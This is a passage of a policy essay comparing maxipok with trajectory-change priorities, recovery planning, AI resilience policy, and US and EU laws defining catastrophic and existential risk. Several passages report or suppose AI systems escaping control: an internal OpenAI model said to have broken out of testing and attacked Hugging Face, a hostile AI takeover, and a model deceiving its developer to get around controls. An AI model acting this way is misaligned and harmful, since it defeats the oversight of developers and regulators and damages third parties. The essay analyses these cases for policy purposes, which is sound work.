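The comparison also measures how large each problem is, whereas a donor or a minister needs to know how much a particular effort would change it. Beckstead had made this criticism of Bostrom's argument, and it applies equally to MacAskill's. Suppose a program lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On MacAskill's figures, another program could match it by raising Flourishing from 10 percent to 10.0125 percent. It is hard to imagine how anyone could tell whether a program had raised Flourishing by such a small amount or lowered it by the same amount. MacAskill regards this as the best argument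 against his view, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are of comparable priority.

### What defenders of maxipok reply

One reply, which Bostrom had already given in his e-mail, is that permanently locking civilization into a "radically suboptimal" state is an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt develops this point in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, responding to the 2026 paper. He suspects that most lock-ins that move us away from the best outcomes would leave us with less than 10 percent of the value we could otherwise have had. If so, preventing such lock-ins would be part of reducing existential risk. He allows for exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between people who use it well and people who don't.

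If he is right, part of the disagreement is about words. MacAskill expects a surviving civilization to achieve under a tenth of what it could. If lock-in is the reason, Bostrom might well count many of those futures as "flawed realization", one of his types of existential catastrophe. But then an "existential catastrophe" could be a world most people would love to live in. This reply also leaves out the world government, which takes only 5 percent.

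Cotton-Barratt also objects to calling maxipok false, because it is a rule of thumb and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. MacAskill and Assadi test the stricter claim that, whenever the long-term stakes are highest, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. They suggest setting "near-best" at 90 percent of the maximum possible impact and "close to near-best" at 88 percent. One exception among the highest-stakes decisions refutes that claim, but a rule of thumb can have many exceptions and still be useful.

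This is a fair defense of maxipok as Bostrom first stated it in 2002, but it is less convincing for his later work. In 2003 he wrote that for utilitarians of a certain kind, reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four", and in the abstract of his 2013 paper he presented maxipok as a "strongly action-guiding principle". Given these statements, readers had some reason to think he meant that nothing else mattered much.

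Cotton-Barratt doesn't think avoiding catastrophe is enough either. In an earlier post, *Beyond Maxipok*, he accepts that futures mostly fall into groups, with the great ones far better than the rest, because a great future requires many correct decisions, which nobody would get right by luck. Great futures therefore come from a process that reliably makes good decisions, so he proposes "good reflective governance" as a second target alongside survival. A person can thus accept most of Dichotomy and still want a second rule. Establishing such a decision process might be an "existential eucatastrophe", a term discussed by Greaves that Ord and Cotton-Barratt suggested for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

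### Agreement and power

Almost everybody opposes extinction. A participant in Tremlett's symposium observed that this wide support makes work to prevent it easier, but also means that others will do it, so an extra person or dollar may achieve more on a neglected problem. MacAskill agreed, and thought neglect mattered more. He estimated that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed them all, while hardly anyone would pay to ensure that people thousands of years from now avoid a subtle moral error. He was also fairly optimistic that work on such neglected problems would prove useful. He had once been very skeptical about work on AI takeover, but donors can now choose among dozens of organizations that work on that or on biological risks.

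Other participants doubted that the $1 trillion reflects what the public wants, since officials designed the underlying figure for much smaller decisions. Even so, his answer is a good one for a philanthropist looking for a neglected cause, though much weaker for a government. A legislature usually has reason not to impose a policy that few citizens want, especially one meant to bind their descendants forever. Tyler John, a grantmaker who takes trajectory changes seriously, described them, in what he called a cynical and oversimplified view, as "longterm power grabs by people with a certain set of values". Rival governments can agree that nobody should release a plague even if they disagree about how people should live in the future.

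That is a reason to prefer policies that postpone permanent choices. MacAskill and Assadi suggest, for example, that treaties on space resources or the rights of digital minds should lapse unless governments renew them, and that countries should temporarily ban space settlement. They also suggest international limits on AI development to allow more time for deliberation. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper, also suggests distributing power over AI so that no single country or company controls it.

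The choice of aim could matter soonest in the control of advanced AI. Suppose a government can license either one closely guarded developer or several competing ones. As an invented example, the chance of existential catastrophe is 4 percent with one developer and 6 percent with several, because competitors cut corners. Maxipok favors the single developer. But suppose concentrating so much power would also make the surviving future 10 percent worse. If an undiminished future has a value of 1, the expected value is 0.96 × 0.9, or 0.864, with one developer and 0.94 with several. The single developer is better only if the permanent loss is below about 2 percent, and a regulator who considers only catastrophe would not estimate that loss.

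The figures could easily support the opposite conclusion, and a single developer might also raise the chance of a dictatorship bad enough to count as a catastrophe itself. In that case, maxipok would already give a reason to oppose having a single developer. The wider view changes the advice mainly for moderate concentrations of power, where a company or a country gains lasting influence without ruining the future. In those cases, a regulator could license the single developer for a fixed term, which would keep its safety advantage and avoid most of the permanent harm. But somebody else must be able to enforce the limit, because an organization that controls the most capable AI may be able to ignore the expiry date.

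Bostrom's e-mail suggests that he might not object to such limits. He thought people could converge on aiming for a civilization that can resolve its moral uncertainty well and find acceptable compromises where it can't. MacAskill calls a similar condition "viatopia", a society with very low existential risk, many moral outlooks and most of its options still open. Cotton-Barratt warns against committing to any particular version yet, because planners who leave out something important might make an irreversible mistake.

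## What else could guide technology policy?

A government can regulate a dangerous technology without taking a view on humanity's long-term future. It could accept that some disasters will happen and plan how to rebuild after them. It could also make hospitals, power grids and software harder to disable, whatever the cause, or set a number of deaths in law as the threshold for certain duties. Supporters of these approaches often present them as replacements for existential risk, but in practice they overlap with it a good deal.

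### Planning for the day after

Fuller doubted that existential risk was a "high concept" and wanted to plan for recovery instead. He thought that a disaster that kills a large part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everyone. In a 2015 essay for the IEET, he complained that Bostrom treats risk as a threat and not as an opportunity. Fuller supports what he calls the proactionary principle, under which people should judge a radical change by the prospects it opens up as well as the harm it might do.

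His model was Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military. Kahn asked what people should do after a nuclear war, and called this "thinking the unthinkable". He helped inspire the film character Dr. Strangelove.

Fuller's 2016 IEET essay assumes that humans are too weak to make a weapon that could annihilate the whole species, and capable enough to recover from the mistakes they make in developing science and technology. If both assumptions are true, we don't need to worry about causing our own extinction, and Kahn's question becomes the useful one. If a nuclear war killed 25 to 50 percent of the world's population, what would the survivors need, and could we invent it now? Fuller thinks governments will agree to work on such inventions more easily than they will agree to measures such as unilateral nuclear disarmament,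 and that the inventions will improve ordinary life even if the war never comes.

Fuller is optimistic about the survivors because he thinks they could learn from the lost civilization, much as the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron observed that countries that industrialize late can do it faster by learning from those that went first. He also borrows archaeology's distinction between "reliable" tools, which are strong enough for every stress their makers expect, and "maintainable" ones, which are easy to repair when something unexpected breaks them. Fuller wants a maintainable society. He seems to have changed his mind, since a year earlier he had praised "overdesign", which he now associates with reliable tools. As a first step, he would have social scientists describe disasters to experts and ordinary people and ask what they would most need to preserve.

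### Too weak to die out, too able not to recover

Fuller offers no evidence for his first premise. Nuclear weapons are the example that best supports it. Ord's estimates imply that humanity would have about a 98% chance of keeping its potential after a full-scale nuclear war, so Ord and Fuller nearly agree about the disaster that Kahn had in mind.

But Fuller's argument works only if the premise holds for every weapon, including those not yet invented. An engineered virus copies itself, so its makers would not need the industrial power of a nuclear state. The median forecasts of extinction in the 2022 tournament were well above zero. Both the forecasts and Fuller's figure of zero are guesses, but Fuller's is much more confident.

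The second premise is more plausible for disasters of the size Kahn considered. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and European civilization continued. But the plague left fields, tools and buildings intact, whereas a nuclear war would destroy cities and might ruin harvests for years. Gerschenkron's idea helps less than Fuller supposes. Germany and Russia could buy foreign machines, hire foreign engineers and borrow foreign money when they industrialized. After a global catastrophe, no richer country would be left to provide these. Libraries and plentiful scrap metal would help the survivors, but few people could restart a chip factory from a manual.

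Recovery planning fails if nobody survives or if the cause of the disaster persists. People who live through a plague can rebuild once the outbreak ends, but people who live through a takeover by a hostile AI would still face an opponent that controls the factories and can stop them from rebuilding. A lasting dictatorship poses the same problem. Ord estimates that AI accounts for more than half of the existential risk this century, and recovery planning would do little about that risk.

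Fuller thinks Bostrom draws too sharp a line between humans and machines, which may merge, and leaves cyborgs out of his scenario. He judges success in the face of such a change largely by whether people, perhaps of the next generation, have come to value the result. He admits that those who don't survive the transition might disagree. This is a poor test for policy, because a totalitarian state that taught every child to love it would pass.

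Even if both of Fuller's premises are true, prevention is still worth a lot. Kahn's war might kill a quarter of all Americans, or about 82 million people. A policy that lowered the chance of such a war by 0.1 percentage points would save about 82,000 lives in expectation, worth $1.2 trillion at the official value of a life. Fuller's premises would remove the reason to rank extinction above everything else, but they don't justify concentrating on the aftermath of a catastrophe and neglecting to prevent one.

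### Did the Cold War prove Kahn right?

Fuller believes that the United States largely followed Kahn's advice and that the Cold War shows the approach works. But there was no nuclear war, so nobody found out whether the recovery plans would have worked. The country also never built the large shelter system Kahn recommended. Deterrence, diplomacy and luck are at least as likely to have kept the peace.

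The 2015 essay also says Kahn's scenarios gave people in the 1960s grounds to promote interracial marriage and buildings accessible to disabled people, on the reasoning that radiation would make bodies more varied and people would have to tolerate the differences. This seems far-fetched. The US Supreme Court relied on equal protection and due process when it struck down the remaining bans on interracial marriage in 1967.

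Fuller's most important example is the internet. He says its makers wanted a distributed network in case a nuclear attack destroyed the more centralized telephone system. That was the purpose of a different network, which the military never built. Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, designed it in the early 1960s to survive a nuclear attack by breaking messages into small blocks and sending each one by whatever route was still working.

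The internet grew out of the ARPANET, which the Defense Department's research agency started in the late 1960s so that scientists in different places could share a few expensive computers. Charles Herzfeld, who directed the agency when it approved the project, later denied that its purpose was to survive a nuclear attack. The designers learned of Baran's work and used similar methods, and the military later valued networks that could keep working after losing some of their parts. So Fuller is right that one of Kahn's colleagues contributed an idea. But the agency built the network to share computers, so the internet's history is a better argument for public research funding than for imagining Doomsday.

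Congress has since asked for something close to what Kahn wanted. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires federal officials to write a strategy for keeping civilians alive after a catastrophe, then test it in an exercise. They must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed at once, that state and local governments barely function, and that the military is too busy to help much. The act gives them almost no new powers, but the assumptions are good ones, because ordinary disaster plans usually rely on outside help.

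### Resilience

Resilience is a society's capacity to absorb a shock, keep working and recover. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy and that policy should be based on resilience instead. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They think it may transform society, but that it will spread only as fast as people and organizations change, and that people will stay in control of it.

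Many others expect a superintelligence that could escape control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will settle this disagreement soon, and point out that a policy that helps in one case can hurt in the other. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence. If AI is a normal technology, the same policy makes a few companies very powerful. It also leaves everyone else dependent on the same few models, so one flaw exposes them all. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

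Narayanan and Kapoor therefore look for policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They sort the candidates into four groups:

- Protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labor markets.
- Building knowledge and skill, through research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers and more technical experts in government.
- Direct defenses, such as early warning systems, compulsory reports of accidents, protection for whistleblowers, and help for people who defend software to use AI themselves.
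- Spreading AI widely, through competition between companies and the release of open models that anyone can download and modify.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. They concede that spreading AI widely could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice works for competition policy, where a regulator can reverse a ruling, but not for open models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

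Kapoor and Narayanan gave more detail in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They would pay security experts to find flaws that hackers could exploit in the systems of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, which lack the means to defend them. To guard against biological attacks, they would have companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, so that officials learn where the defenses fail. These measures would also work against terrorists who don't use AI.

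They think history supports their view. When worms began to spread across the internet, software companies improved their products and paid people who reported flaws, while governments didn't restrict access to computers. Programs that search for such flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have gained a lot from them. The essay admits that the change was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down some of the largest shopping sites.

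Once a software flaw is found, somebody has to fix it, and a school or a small hospital may have nobody to do it. A defender who knows about a flaw but hasn't fixed it is not much safer, and anyone with a similar AI model may find the same flaw. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an effort to find weaknesses in important software before attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan call it important but insufficient, and say that wider protection will take investment and planning.

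*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) plots views of AI on two axes, which are how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the human and institutional obstacles that slow that change. Many heads of AI companies take only the power seriously, as do some of their fiercest critics. People who want to protect existing professions and rules take only the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and colleagues want more work by people who take both seriously, and have founded a research organization to do it.

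Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast says superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a skeptic replies that clinical trials take years. They agree with the skeptic but then ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe. On risk, they regard training AI to follow human wishes as only one of many defenses, and they call resilience the most neglected.

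That may be changing. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that British searches for the term rose by 4,500 percent in a year and that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". The commitment does not guarantee spending, and such a popular term can soon be applied to almost anything. But if the money goes to early warning and better defenses, it will pay for much of what Shulman and Thornley proposed in their $400 billion package against global catastrophes. People who reject the idea of existential risk would often fund the same measures as people who build their careers on it.

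### When the evidence would come too late

They disagree about restrictions on AI itself. Kapoor and Narayanan's May essay calls a government's action "extraordinary" if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that did not cause the harm directly, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. A month later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, a measure that seems to have had all three features.

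This standard is reasonable for most technologies, but for some dangers the best evidence is the disaster itself. Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that we could find out through research. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the doubt. But the asteroid's course didn't change while astronomers measured it, whereas AI companies keep building more capable systems while researchers study the old ones, so researchers may find the answer only after the danger has arrived.

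Later evidence has also weakened two of the empirical claims in *AI as Normal Technology*. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no examples of AI being adopted rapidly for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core operations of American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks. If the power grid depends on AI, a failure of the AI may take down both the grid and any defense that relies on it.

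Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a badly behaved system would fail early tests, long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. But Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that OpenAI's leading internal model broke out of its testing environment without being told to and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In one sense the model failed its test, as they predicted, but it did harm outside the company during the test, so caution about deployment came too late to prevent it.

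The essay *AI is not normal technology* also objects that, even if AI's effects have arrived gradually so far, this doesn't show that they will continue to. It still argues that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, but for the opposite reason, since defenders need AI even more if it is abnormally powerful.

The phrase "no regret" obscures part of the disagreement. Suppose a resilience program costs $100 billion, brings $150 billion in ordinary benefits such as fewer hacked hospitals, and removes 5 percent of the risk that AI kills everyone. In this invented example, licensing the most capable models costs $500 billion in lost benefits and removes 20 percent of that risk. The table counts only Americans now alive, valued at $14.2 million each, without discounting.

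| Risk that AI kills everyone | Net benefit of resilience | Net benefit of licensing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $73 billion | −$406 billion |
| 5% | $11.8 trillion | $46.4 trillion |

The resilience program is better than doing nothing at either level of risk. But a government that chose it over licensing would greatly regret the choice if the risk was 5 percent. On these figures, licensing is worth its cost at any risk above about 0.05 percent, so the government still has to estimate how likely the catastrophe is. It could also adopt both policies.

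Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the 20 percent. They think restrictions can't hold for long, because the methods are widely known and freely available models are only months behind the best ones. Restrictions might even raise the risk by keeping AI from defenders. Leicht instead concludes from the same trend that today's most dangerous abilities will reach open models unless somebody intervenes. A delay of a few months could help a great deal if defenders use it, for example if a hospital repairs its software in that time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that giving defenders early access to new models could help in this way.

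They are also less opposed to precaution than they sound. Screening DNA orders restricts customers before anyone has been hurt, which is precaution by their own definition. They prefer it because it applies to a physical step that every attacker has to take and leaves AI research alone. That is a good reason where such a step exists, but it is less clear what the equivalent would be for an AI system that escapes control.

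Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid overregulating now but build up the expertise and powers they would need to regulate well if that became necessary. Little is lost if the danger turns out to be small. But the approach depends on someone noticing in time that regulation has become necessary, and *Radical Optionality* itself warns that delay has its own risks. Deciding in advance what should trigger action would help, and several legislatures have tried something like this.

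### What the law counts as a catastrophe

American law already defines existential risk. The 2022 act, in the U.S. Code, defines it as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This is narrower than Bostrom's definition because it excludes a permanent dictatorship. The act separately defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back civilization on a global scale. The Senate's version also mentioned events that "destroy" civilization, according to ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). Removing "destroy" probably changed nothing, because anything that destroys civilization also harms it.

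This act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to report to Congress on the risks over the next 30 years, including very unlikely ones, but it requires nothing of companies. Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues (2024) produced the first assessment at RAND. PolicyRisk's *§823 Report Required* shows that the reporting duty was still in the code in September 2026. A report is due only every ten years, though, which is a long time to wait for an official view of AI. The next is due in 2033.

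California's legislature chose a much lower threshold and put the duties on developers. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

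The numbers came out of negotiation. An earlier version that the California Assembly analyzed set the threshold at more than 100 people. The two limits in the final law are still roughly consistent, since $1 billion is the official value of about 70 lives.

New York's RAISE Act went through a larger change. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 addressed "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk" and adopts California's threshold of more than 50 people. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and New York opened registration for the largest developers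 in November.

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which it does not define by a number of deaths. The term covers risks that come from the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affect the European market, either because many people use the models or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model that caused widespread discrimination could therefore pose a systemic risk even if it killed no one. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

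| Law | Term | What counts | Who must do what | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US act of 2022 | Existential risk | Human extinction | Government must assess and report | In force |
| US act of 2022 | Global catastrophic risk | Significant harm or setback to civilization worldwide | Government must assess and report | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Over 50 people killed or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | Developers must publish safety plans, follow them and report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
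| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Catastrophic risk | As in California | Large developers must register and publish safety plans; all must report incidents | Begins January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | Large effects on the market, health, safety, rights or society | Developers must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |

Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

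### Would another word change what developers do?

If California's legislators had written "existential" instead of "catastrophic", developers would have to assess only dangers that could end humanity's prospects, and could leave out a model that might help someone kill ten thousand people. Requiring developers to report harm from an existential risk would also make no sense, because there might be no survivors to receive the report. A threshold of 50 people works much better for a reporting law because it covers smaller disasters, which are often the only warning people get.

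The wording also limits the problem of Pascal's mugging. A risk has to be "foreseeable and material" to count, so developers need not address every far-fetched scenario. But the law puts a model that might kill 60 people in the same category as one that might kill everyone. SB 53 lets developers set several thresholds and apply stricter safeguards at the higher ones, but it doesn't require them to treat extinction as worse than 60 deaths. The law also does not cover the gradual erosion that worries Kasirzadeh, because the harm must come from a single incident.

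A law's effect on developers depends more on what it requires or forbids than on what it calls the risk. The original RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also required them to specify protections that would reduce that risk. Under the amended act, they must instead publish a framework describing how they handle thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026) lists duties to register, publish and report, but no ban on deployment. A ban on unreasonable risks could force a company to hold back a finished model, while a duty to describe its policy could do so only if the company had promised in that policy to hold such models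 back.

California does make companies keep such promises. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check, and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. New York may do better, since in November its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York's fines are small, though. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists them as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, while the law's strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A first fine would cost the smallest of these at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

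Incident reports matter most for anyone worried about existential risk, but SB 53 might not cover an important kind of incident. A developer must report losing control of a model if someone died or was injured. It must also report a model that deceived the developer to get around its controls, even if nobody was hurt, provided that the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. A model that escaped and attacked another company's computers, without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone, might meet neither condition. A government would want to hear about such an event before a worse one happened. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that state laws may be poorly suited to events like the attack on Hugging Face. It adds that the European rules could also miss them unless regulators interpret the rules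 in light of their purpose.

No federal law yet places comparable duties on developers. If Congress writes one, the wording of its risk standard could matter a good deal. Suppose the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an "imminent" catastrophic risk. That standard would be much harder to meet than "foreseeable and material", so it would protect companies from officials who act on a hunch, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor want. But if a model can break out during testing, the government may not have time to go to court between the first clear sign of danger and the harm.
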